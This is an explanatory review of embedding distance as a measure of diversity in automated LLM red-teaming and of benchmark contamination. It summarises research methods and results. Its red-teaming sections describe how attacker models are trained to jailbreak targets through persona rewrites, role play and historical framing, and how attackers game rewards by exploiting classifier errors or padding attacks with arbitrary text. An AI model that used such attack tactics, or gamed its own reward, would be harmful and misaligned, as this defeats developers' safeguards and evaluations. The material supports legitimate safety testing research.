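# Embedding distance as a measure of attack diversity and benchmark contamination

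## What do embedding distances measure, and what are they used for?

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent a piece of text. These models place texts with similar meanings near one another, so the distance between two vectors can stand in for the difference in meaning between the texts. Document search relies on this idea. Researchers who test large language models also use embedding distance to judge whether a collection of attacks on a model is varied, and whether a model's training data contains questions from a test later used to evaluate it. These judgments are reliable only if embedding distance corresponds to attack diversity or contamination, respectively.

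### From text to vector

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how an embedding model turns a text into a vector. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a vector for each token based on that token and the ones around it. Pooling combines the token vectors into one vector of fixed length, most often by averaging them (mean pooling). A ten-word question and a long paragraph therefore get vectors with the same number of coordinates, usually between a few hundred and a few thousand.

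Averaging the token vectors that a general-purpose language model computes internally produces a poor embedding. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used seven collections of sentence pairs with similarity ratings and measured how well the closeness of the vectors reproduced the order of the ratings. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, while an older and cruder method, which averages one fixed vector per word regardless of context, scored 61.32. The BERT score rose to 74.89 after Reimers and Gurevych trained the model further on about a million sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

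The gain comes from the training task. BERT's original task was to predict missing words, and nothing in that task rewards putting paraphrases side by side. An embedding model learns from comparisons. One version in *Sentence-BERT* uses triplets: an anchor sentence *a*, a sentence *p* that belongs with it, and a sentence *n* that does not. With ‖*a* − *p*‖ for the distance between two embeddings, the training minimises

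max(‖*a* − *p*‖ − ‖*a* − *n*‖ + 1, 0),

which reaches zero only when *p* lies at least one unit closer to the anchor than *n* does.

Current models apply the same principle at a larger scale. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, use the now-standard method. They train a language model first on many loosely matched text pairs, with the other texts in each batch as counter-examples, and then on labelled pairs with deliberately hard counter-examples. They pool by averaging, scale each embedding to length 1 and compare embeddings by the angle between them. The underlying language model still matters a good deal. Among their English models with a billion parameters, one pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens averaged 57.56 on the test tasks. A model of the same general type pretrained on about 20 billion tokens averaged 52.93 after identical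 embedding training.

Averaging also discards information, because two texts can have quite different sets of token vectors and nearly the same average. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) devised a score from 0 to 1 for how much of this difference the average hides, and computed it on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. Plain BERT scored 0.396, while two embedding models built on it, E5 and GTE, scored 0.029 and 0.018. The loss is mostly small in models trained for similarity, with one exception. The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, worse than the 0.242 of the general model it started from.

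Embedding distance is specific to each model, because the pairs a model is trained on determine which texts count as similar. Baidya gives the example of a model trained to put paraphrases close together, which will not necessarily put a question near its correct long answer because the two share so little wording.

### Cosine and Euclidean distance

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

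cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the tips of the vectors. When both vectors have length 1, the two are closely tied:

‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2(*a* · *b*) = 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*).

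When embeddings are scaled to unit length, squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so ranking texts by their distance from a given text produces the same order with either measure.

For a simple example, suppose three texts have the two-dimensional embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), all of length 1.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
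|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| A and C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The average in the third column, 0.53, is the mean pairwise distance of the set. With cosine distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. In the same column, the distance from A to C is 1.0, but the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. This doesn't matter for finding the nearest neighbour, but it can affect averages. Take a second set of three texts in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Its mean cosine distance is 0.50, which makes it less diverse than the first set, but its mean Euclidean distance is 1.00, which makes it more diverse. The margins here are small, but the ranking depends on the distance measure even though the embeddings are the same.

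### Red-teaming and the variety of attacks

Red-teaming is the practice of writing prompts meant to make a model misbehave, so that its developers learn where it is weak. Human testers are slow and expensive, so *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) studies the automated form, in which a second language model writes the attacks and receives a reward when the target's answer is harmful. The standard summary of the results is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that a judge deems successful. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching program or a language model prompted to decide, known as an LLM judge.

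Testing can have a high success rate and still be very narrow. Hong and colleagues explain that automated methods tend to become narrow because, once the attacking model has found a few prompts that work, training reinforces those prompts and doesn't reward finding others. Ninety successes in a hundred attempts may then be the same weakness found ninety times. Testers therefore also want to measure how varied the attacks are.

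An older way to measure a set's diversity is to compare words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and BLEU scores a text by how many of its n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text against the rest of the set and averages the results, so a lower value means more varied phrasing. Hong and colleagues compute it on runs of two to five. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that measures of this kind capture only surface variation. Two attacks can make the same request by the same trick without sharing a phrase, and embeddings are supposed to detect that similarity. Su and colleagues collected 21 formulas that reduce a set of embeddings to a single diversity score, and found that mean pairwise distance was the most widely used.

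### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a standard test for models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

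Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in the training data. It inflates the score, since the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found that only nine had enough public information to judge the overlap.

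The common check for contamination is n-gram overlap, which flags a training text that shares a long enough run with a test item. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that the developers of GPT-3 set the limit at 13 tokens and those of GPT-4 at 50 characters. The method is fast, but it misses paraphrases and translations and wrongly flags stock phrases. The matches Zhang and colleagues found between benchmarks and a public training corpus included the alphabet written out as a list, quotations from news stories, and the standard explanation of *B* and *h* in a volume formula. Yang and colleagues give the example of two unrelated algebra questions whose answer options are laid out identically.

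An embedding search for contamination compares the directions of embeddings instead of looking for shared runs of words. The checker computes an embedding for every training and test item, finds the training items closest to each test item, and treats a cosine similarity above some threshold as a sign of contamination. The search is meant to find semantic duplicates, which are items with the same content in different words.

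### One number, opposite readings

| | Diversity score | Contamination check |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | The attacks in a set with one another | Each test item with the training data |
| Relies on | A summary of the whole set, usually an average | The nearest match |
| Low similarity suggests | Varied attacks, the desired result | No duplicate |
| High similarity suggests | Repetitive attacks | A possible duplicate |
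| Cost of reading too much difference | False confidence in the breadth of testing | Inflated benchmark scores |
| Cost of reading too much likeness | Good attacks discarded, effort wasted on needless variation | Useful training data thrown away |

Errors in embedding similarity also affect the two uses differently. A diversity score can average over all pairs of attacks, and a thousand attacks form 499,500 pairs, so one exact duplicate hardly changes the average. Random errors in individual similarities largely cancel out, but an error that pushes most pairs in the same direction does not. A contamination check depends on the highest similarities, because a single match among billions of training items is enough to matter. The more unrelated items there are, the more likely one of them is to score high by accident.

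Yang and colleagues measured how much a missed duplicate can inflate a benchmark score. They reworded the GSM8K test problems until an n-gram check no longer flagged them, then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the reworded problems. Its score rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the same model rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent after sixteen passes over reworded questions and options. These are close to worst cases, since a real training set would rarely contain a paraphrase of an entire test and repeat it so often. But they show that rewording test items does not prevent inflated scores. Lowering the similarity threshold catches more reworded items, but it also flags legitimate material, because a question on American history resembles other questions on American history whether or not it duplicates one of them.

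The harm from poor coverage is harder to quantify in red-teaming, because nobody sees the attacks that the testers never tried. Hong and colleagues state that poor coverage leaves many prompts that would trigger unwanted answers untested. A diversity score is at best an indirect guide to coverage, since a thousand well-spread attacks may still omit an entire family. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, observe that pairwise similarities indicate how alike the items in a set are but not what the set lacks.

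### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers could not observe traits like personality directly and had to argue that questionnaire scores tracked them. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed, 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity.

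A measure can be precise and repeatable without being valid. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, but the resulting success rate would be worthless as a measure of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it should cover. Embedding distances are very repeatable, because the same model gives the same text practically the same vector on every run, but that doesn't show what the vector captures.

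Nguyen and Ploeger apply this thinking to diversity scores and suggest tests borrowed from the social sciences. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same kind of diversity, and it should separate sets already known to differ in it. Bean and colleagues, writing about measurement in general, add that a score should not track things unrelated to what it is meant to measure. All of these tests require first deciding which kind of difference the score should measure.

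Attacks can differ in their goal (the harmful thing the attacker wants from the model), their strategy (a tactic such as role play or a hypothetical framing) or their wording. Chouldechova and colleagues formally separate the goal from the way the attacker pursues it. They define a base prompt, which states the harmful request, and a jailbreak (an attack that gets past a model's safeguards), which transforms that prompt into another. A hundred role-play attacks with different goals vary in subject matter but use one strategy, while ten attacks that use different strategies for the same goal share their subject matter but probe ten possible weaknesses. A tester who wants to know how many kinds of defence the attacks have tried should prefer the second set, but it is far from obvious that measuring distances between whole texts will give that set a higher diversity score.

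A test item can similarly be divided into its task (the kind of problem), its content (the particular facts or quantities, and hence the answer) and its wording. One GSM8K problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each, which earns her 18 dollars. In the version by Yang and colleagues, the ducks "produce" the eggs and breakfast becomes a "morning meal". Only the wording has changed, so this is a duplicate. If the original's 16 were changed to 20, the wording would stay almost identical, but the answer would become 26 dollars. Whether a training item of this second kind counts as contamination is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues prefer the neutral term "train-test overlap", partly because overlap is not always a fault. They ultimately want to measure how far a model generalises, and they allow that overlap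 at the level of a whole task could bear on that too. Applying a similarity threshold implicitly decides whether such an item counts, and the result depends on which features most affect the embedding.

Several factors besides goal, strategy, task or content can affect an embedding distance: the texts' length, vocabulary, style, topic and language; anisotropy (the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions); the embedding model; and the formula that combines many distances into one score.

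## How do automated red-teaming systems compute and reward diversity?

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce the outputs with the highest rewards. The attacking model tended to repeat attacks that worked. Later systems added a reward for differing from earlier attacks, and many of them use embeddings to compute that difference.

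### Why success alone leads to repetition

Hong and colleagues set out the basic objective. The attacking model π receives an instruction and writes an attack *x*, the target replies with *y*, and a classifier gives the reply a score R(*y*), such as the probability that it is toxic. Training maximises the average value of

R(*y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's word choices have moved from those of the language model it started as. This term, weighted by β, discourages gibberish.

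Neither term depends on what the attacker has already written, so the thousandth copy of an attack gets the same reward as the first. Hong and colleagues list nine attacks that this kind of training produced against Dolly, an open instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, and eight of them are versions of the same question.

They also tried the simpler remedies. A larger β made the attacks more varied but less successful, because it kept the attacker close to a model with no particular skill at attacking. A higher sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, helped only a little. Stephen Casper and colleagues had proposed in 2023 to reward variety in the target's replies, but under that reward the attacker kept reusing a few attacks that drew different replies each time.

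### The curiosity reward

Curiosity-driven red-teaming, the method of Hong and colleagues, borrows an idea from robotics and video games, where a learning agent earns extra reward for reaching states it has not seen before. The attacker's reward becomes

R(*y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E log π(*x*) + λ_B B_BLEU(*x*) + λ_C B_cos(*x*).

The third term is an entropy bonus. π(*x*) is the probability that the attacker assigns to its own attack, so an improbable attack receives a larger reward than a predictable one. This makes the attacker more random, but the bonus does not depend on earlier attacks, so the attacker could still repeat the same few at random.

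The last two terms do depend on history. Let *H* be the collection of all attacks written so far in training and φ(*x*) the embedding of attack *x*. Then

B_BLEU(*x*) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU(*x*, *n*),

B_cos(*x*) = −(1/|*H*|) Σ cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*)), summed over every *x′* in *H*.

The first novelty term falls as the attack shares more word sequences of length *n* with earlier attacks. The second, the cosine term, falls as the attack's embedding gets closer, on average, to those of earlier attacks. Hong and colleagues print the cosine term as a plain sum with squared vector lengths in the denominator, but *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the method to improve on it, describes the term as an average. The squares make no difference for embeddings of length 1. Both novelty terms have a weight of 1, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01. Attacks phrased as instructions also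 receive a penalty for gibberish, because random strings would otherwise easily score as novel.

The attacker in all the experiments was the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 137 million parameters. In the first experiment, it added words to the opening of a film review to make another GPT-2 continue it with something toxic. Over 100,000 attacks, the curiosity reward produced about the same share of toxic replies as the other reinforcement learning methods, but higher diversity on both Self-BLEU and embedding distance. In the second experiment, the attacker wrote instructions for Dolly and for a GPT-2 model that follows instructions, and the curiosity reward also raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring helped here because successful attacks were harder to find.

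The third experiment is harder to interpret because at least some of its successes were the classifier's mistakes. The attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic output, to give replies the classifier marked as toxic. The four examples in the main text are harmless questions about a career in medicine, cooking, parenthood and college football. The replies are muddled but polite, yet the classifier gave them toxicity probabilities between 51 and 94 percent. A search for new text that scores highly will find errors in the classifier as readily as weaknesses in the target model.

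Hong and colleagues also tested the reward terms separately. The entropy bonus slightly raised embedding diversity but did not improve Self-BLEU diversity. The Self-BLEU reward raised both, and combining all the terms gave the highest diversity. Rewarding new phrases through Self-BLEU was therefore enough to increase the distance between embeddings. The new phrases may have introduced new subjects, but the result would be the same if the embeddings partly reflected wording.

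### Average and nearest-neighbour novelty

Averaging over the whole history causes a problem that grows as training goes on. Zhao and colleagues consider an attack with *t* predecessors, followed directly by a near-copy at a tiny cosine distance ε. The copy lies about as far from all the older attacks as the original did, and only one new comparison enters the average. The change in the novelty reward must therefore lie between

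(ε − 2)/(*t* + 1) and ε/(*t* + 1).

After 1,000 attacks, repeating one lowers the attacker's novelty reward by at most 0.002. The main runs in *DiveR-CT* produced 512,000 attacks each, and by the end of such a run a repeat could lower the reward by at most about 0.000004. An attacker that has found one unusual attack can therefore keep repeating it and still receive a high novelty reward.

The Self-BLEU term is less exposed to this, because BLEU compares each word sequence with whichever earlier text matches it best. An exact repeat scores as a complete overlap however long the history is. Zhao and colleagues bring the embedding term closer to this behaviour by averaging only over the *k* earlier attacks most similar to the new one, with *k* set to 16:

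B_near(*x*) = −(1/*k*) Σ cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*)), summed over the *k* nearest *x′* in *H*.

The two versions can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose the attacker has written attacks A and B, which are much alike, and C, which is unlike either. The attacker has two candidates for a fourth attack, a near-copy of C and one that only partly resembles the earlier attacks. The table uses a single nearest neighbour and gives novelty as 1 minus the similarity, which ranks attacks in the same order as the formulas above.

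| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average novelty | Nearest-neighbour novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| New attack | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The copy scores higher on average distance because C was far from everything else and its copy is too, but the new attack scores much higher on nearest-neighbour distance.

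With a history this short, the average soon stops favouring another version of C over the new attack, but with a long history this takes many more versions. Suppose 999 ordinary attacks replace A and B and the similarities stay the same, so that any two versions of C have a similarity of 0.95. Under the average, another version of C earns more than the new attack until the history contains 727 versions of C. With the 16 nearest neighbours, the new attack earns more once the history contains eight.

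*DiveR-CT* also changes how the attacker is rewarded for success. Zhao and colleagues see little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, so their attacker only has to keep its average score above a threshold and can otherwise pursue novelty. The weight on this requirement rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once it is above. The curiosity method uses a fixed weight, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge has to be tuned or novelty may dominate. Zhao and colleagues found that with default weights, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply against the better-defended chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

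Because diversity usually falls as attack success rises, *DiveR-CT* compares methods at similar success rates. At about 87 percent, the successful attacks had a mean pairwise distance of 0.031 with the success-only reward, 0.360 with the curiosity reward and 0.378 with the paper's own method. The last two figures are more than ten times the first, but the difference between them is within the margins of error, which were 0.024 and 0.012 over three runs. That difference was larger at lower success rates. The curiosity reward reached 0.363 and the paper's method 0.391 at about 69 percent, and 0.355 and 0.402 when fewer than half the attacks succeeded.

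The proof shows that the incentive to avoid repetition fades, but not that attackers exploit this. To examine whether they do, Zhao and colleagues projected the attacks' embeddings onto two dimensions and tracked them through training. Attacks from the curiosity method stretched mostly in one direction, while those from *DiveR-CT* covered the area more evenly. The researchers also put the nearest-neighbour term into the curiosity method without changing anything else. Mean pairwise distance rose to 0.387, compared with 0.355 for the original method at a slightly lower success rate.

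### The same reward with an exponential penalty

The average over past attacks is still in use. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, train three models in turn: an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that judges the defender's replies. The attacker starts from a plain harmful request and wraps it in a tactic. Its reward is

(success against several defending models) + (a bonus for keeping the original meaning) − (a diversity penalty).

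The penalty uses the two similarities from the curiosity method, Self-BLEU and average cosine similarity, but compares the new attack only with earlier successful ones. Each similarity *s* then passes through an exponential function,

penalty(*s*) = e^(*ks*) − 1, with *k* = ln(11/6) ≈ 0.61,

and the attacker loses a weighted sum of the two results. As printed, the similarities carry the minus sign they had as rewards, but the penalty works as described only if they are positive.

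The exponential is meant to penalize high similarity more than proportionally, but the effect is mild. A similarity of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.35 and a similarity of 1 gives 0.83, while a linear penalty with the same endpoints would give 0.42 at 0.5. Because the function applies to the average similarity and not to each pair, the argument of Zhao and colleagues still holds for the embedding term. If one more repeat hardly changes the average, it hardly changes the exponential either.

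Tan and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the mean of the same two similarities across 1,000 attacks. They compared the full system with versions that lacked the penalty, the joint training of the three models, or both. The last two columns give attack success rates against a weakly defended model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a stronger one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Training | Diversity score | Success, weaker target (%) | Success, stronger target (%) |
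|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Joint training only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Without the penalty or joint training, the attacker produced practically a single template. It beat the weaker target almost every time and the stronger one almost never, so testing only on the weaker target would have made the worst attacker look like the best. The penalty contributed less than joint training did. In joint training, the defender keeps learning, so old attacks stop working and the attacker has to change. However, joint training can also lose diversity in other set-ups.

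### When the reward is also the result

In the table above, the attacker that scored 0.588 was trained with a penalty on the same two similarities that make up the diversity score. The attacker that scored 0.514 was trained without that penalty, so its score is better evidence of whether joint training produces variety.

Most of this literature evaluates attackers on the same kind of diversity score it trains them to improve. Hong and colleagues reward low Self-BLEU and low cosine similarity, then report Self-BLEU and embedding distance. Zhao and colleagues use one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, both to reward the attacker and to compute the embedding scores they report. A better score shows that the training optimised what it rewarded. The attacks may have become more varied in tactics, or the attacker may have learned to change something else that moves the embedding. Reinforcement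 learning will tend to favour whichever is easier. The comparison also puts baselines that were not trained on the score at a disadvantage, regardless of how well they cover the target's weaknesses.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao and colleagues made a direct comparison of this kind, varying only the number of earlier attacks in the novelty reward and keeping the success rate near 69 percent. The last column gives the Vendi score, an alternative to the mean that estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Higher values indicate more diversity in every column.

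| Novelty computed against | Mean pairwise distance | 1 − Self-BLEU | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier attacks | 0.411 | 0.792 | 0.117 |
| The 16 nearest | 0.391 | 0.834 | 0.123 |
| The single nearest | 0.388 | 0.837 | 0.113 |

The attacker trained to maximise average distance had the highest average distance but the lowest diversity of wording. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high average to the training objective. The differences are small for three runs, and the margins on the average distances overlap. Still, someone comparing the attackers by average distance alone would choose the reward that the proof shows to be defective.

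The published examples suggest the same thing. Ten come from the curiosity method, whose mean pairwise distance was more than ten times that of the success-only attacker. Eight of these are yes-or-no questions that begin with "are" or "were", and most of them attribute something bad to a group of people. The groups and accusations change, and some of the words are invented compounds, but the approach is nearly constant. Ten hand-picked examples can't settle the matter, but they do show that attacks can be far apart in embedding space and still share a single tactic.

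Zhao and colleagues checked their success rates by scoring the attacks again with a second toxicity classifier that was not used in training. The attacker that only maximised toxicity lost much of its apparent success, while *DiveR-CT* kept more of its own. Diversity could be checked in the same way, by recomputing the distances with a different embedding model. This would remove the advantage of having trained on one model's quirks, but not any weakness that embedding models share.

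The results for *DiveR-CT* are more mixed on measures that the attacker did not train on. One such measure is the share of three-word sequences in the whole collection that are distinct. *DiveR-CT* scored higher than the curiosity method at a success rate of about 87 percent (0.555 to 0.444), but slightly lower at about 69 percent (0.648 to 0.673).

The more convincing evidence for *DiveR-CT* comes from two results that don't depend on diversity scores or on where an embedding model places a text. First, Zhao and colleagues paired successful attacks with refusals and used them to retrain the target. Targets retrained on *DiveR-CT* attacks resisted three separate sets of attacks better than those retrained on the curiosity method's attacks. Second, with a newer safety classifier in the reward, *DiveR-CT* found attacks related to cybersecurity, a category that the other methods missed.

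Another approach requires the search to meet a diversity condition. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) set a limit on Self-BLEU and looked for as many successful attacks as possible within it. Their search picks each new attack by its predicted success minus a multiple of the Self-BLEU it would add, and adjusts the multiple as it goes. It uses embeddings only to predict which attacks will succeed. Against BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot from Meta, one version found more than three times as many successful attacks as the baselines within 20,000 queries. The main result is a count of successful attacks, which is easier to interpret than a diversity score, but the Self-BLEU limit applies only to the attacks' wording.

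Self-BLEU depends on the size of a set, because each text in a larger set has more texts to overlap with. To compare sets of different sizes, Lee and colleagues draw 100 random subsets of equal size from each set and average the scores. Hong and colleagues do the same, with subsets of 100 attacks.

### Distances between attack embeddings

PersonaTeaming avoids optimising its own distance scores, because the attacker never receives them as a reward. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests from a public collection and had a language model rewrite each one in the voice of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They added this step to RainbowPlus, which rewrites requests by risk category and style of attack. Each version of the system produced 2,000 attacks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote the attacks, served as the target and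 judged the replies.

Their distance scores try to isolate what made an attack work. An "attack embedding" is the difference between two ordinary embeddings. In one version it is

φ(successful attack) − φ(nearest failed attack),

and in the other

φ(successful attack) − φ(seed),

where the seed is the request from which the attack grew. Each score is the mean Euclidean distance over all pairs of these difference vectors. Deng and colleagues intend the first to capture the smallest change in meaning that turns a safe reply into an unsafe one, and the second to capture how the rewriting changed the request.

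Subtraction is an attractive idea, because it might separate the tactic from the goal. Take two attacks with embeddings *p*₁ and *p*₂ and seeds *s*₁ and *s*₂. The distance between their attack embeddings is the length of

(*p*₁ − *s*₁) − (*p*₂ − *s*₂) = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

If role play moved every request's embedding by the same vector, two role-play attacks with different goals would have a distance of zero, as they should in a measure of tactics. But it is an open question whether the embedding model shifts all requests the same way for a given tactic. The formula also counts one attack as two when two different seeds lead to it, because then *p*₁ = *p*₂ and the distance equals the distance between the seeds.

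The published values suggest that the changes were also more than small edits. The average squared distance between a large number of vectors cannot exceed about twice their average squared length. For embeddings of length 1, which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 normally produces, the baseline's seed distance of 1.65 means that successful attacks had an average cosine similarity of at most about 0.32 with their own seeds. At that similarity, much of the request has probably changed along with the tactic.

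Another weakness of the version based on failed attacks is that the nearest failure may differ from the successful attack in several respects at once. It may also differ in no respect that matters, because a language model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. The distance to the nearest failure also depends on how many failures there are.

| Version | Attack success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Distance, nearest failure | Distance, seed |
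|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| With historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.85 |
| With generated ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

The historical revisionist persona more than doubled the success rate, mainly by moving requests into the past. Its attacks shared more vocabulary than the baseline's, yet neither distance fell. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that the attacks remained distinct apart from their shared persona. It could also mean that the distances don't detect repeated use of the same trick, and the table doesn't provide enough information to tell which explanation is right. The distances were not used as a reward, which makes them harder to inflate but doesn't establish what they measure.

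*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to six target models and used Self-BLEU as the main diversity score, supplemented by the two distances. The historical revisionist again had the highest average success rate, 0.257 against 0.153 for the baseline, but its wording was slightly less varied. Expert attacker personas generated afresh for each request beat the baseline on both success rate (0.223) and diversity score (0.632 against 0.592). Generated ordinary users had the most varied wording and the largest seed distance, but succeeded only a little more often than the baseline. Deng and colleagues suggest that details of a persona's daily life mostly change the setting and vocabulary of an attack, while an explicit motive makes it more likely to succeed. If so, the personas that raise the diversity scores most are not the ones that expose the most weaknesses.

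## Do attacks that lie far apart use different strategies?

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an attacking model could do well on the usual diversity measures while relying on a small set of tactics. They had tried to prevent repetition by giving the attacker many different goals. The attacks covered different subjects but often followed the same pattern. Two of the published examples request a satirical opinion piece, one about protesters and the other about transgender people. A measure that responds mainly to subject matter will count such attacks as varied, so the researchers tried to remove the goal from each embedding and reward the attacker for differences in what was left.

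### Removing the goal from an embedding

The attacker receives a goal and a plain example of an attack that pursues it, then writes a sequence of its own attacks, five in training and ten in testing. After each attempt, it receives a message with the result and a request for a different attack. From the second attempt on, part of its reward depends on how far the new attack is from its earlier ones.

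To find the part of the embedding that represents goals, Beutel and colleagues embed all the example attacks in a training batch. These vectors span a subspace, which contains every vector that one can reach by scaling them and adding them together. A standard procedure called QR decomposition finds a set of perpendicular vectors *Q* that spans the same subspace. The style embedding of an attack *p* is then

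φ_style(*p*) = φ(*p*) − φ(*p*)*P*, with *P* = *Q*(*Q*ᵀ*Q*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀ.

The term φ(*p*)*P* is the part of the attack's embedding that lies inside the goal subspace. Subtracting it leaves a vector perpendicular to every example in the batch. Before some rescaling, the diversity reward for the newest attack *p_T* is

1 − max cos(φ_style(*p_t*), φ_style(*p_T*)), taken over all earlier attempts *p_t*.

Suppose the batch has one example, with embedding (1, 0, 0), and the attacker writes two attacks, with embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The two attacks have a cosine similarity of 0.64, so without the subtraction the reward for the second attack would be 0.36. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), which are perpendicular, so the reward rises to 1.

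Beutel and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table gives their results for attacks meant to elicit unsafe content. The diversity scores in both columns are calculated from average cosine similarities, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no attack training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
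| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded for its assigned goal and for staying near the example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| The same, in sequences, with overall distance rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| The same, in sequences, with style distance rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Each of the last two attackers did better on the measure that matched its reward. Beutel and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works as intended, but a score that matches the training reward is weak evidence, as it was for the curiosity reward. The margins over three runs are also wide. The style diversity of 0.38 has a margin of 0.14, and the success rate of the curiosity reward has a margin of 0.42.

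The curiosity reward produced four times the overall diversity score of the success-only reward, but Beutel and colleagues describe its attacks as "fairly uniform to the human eye". They also noticed that an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a length penalty, which did not entirely solve the problem. In one published sequence, the attacker trained on style distance makes the same plain request in its first and tenth attempts, and the main difference is a meaningless phrase at the end of the tenth.

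### What is left after the subtraction

The style embedding contains whatever the examples do not span. This can include the tactic, but also vocabulary, tone, length and details of the subject, and the formula does not separate the tactic from the rest. The examples are complete texts with their own phrasing, so if some of them already use a tactic, the subtraction may remove part of it along with the goals.

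The untrained attacker in the first row of the table illustrates the difficulty. It has the highest style diversity, and it also scored highest in a separate test on prompt injection, at 0.78 against 0.62 for the attacker trained on style distance. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that the target model retrieves. Yet in the published examples from this test, the untrained attacker copies the example it received almost word for word.

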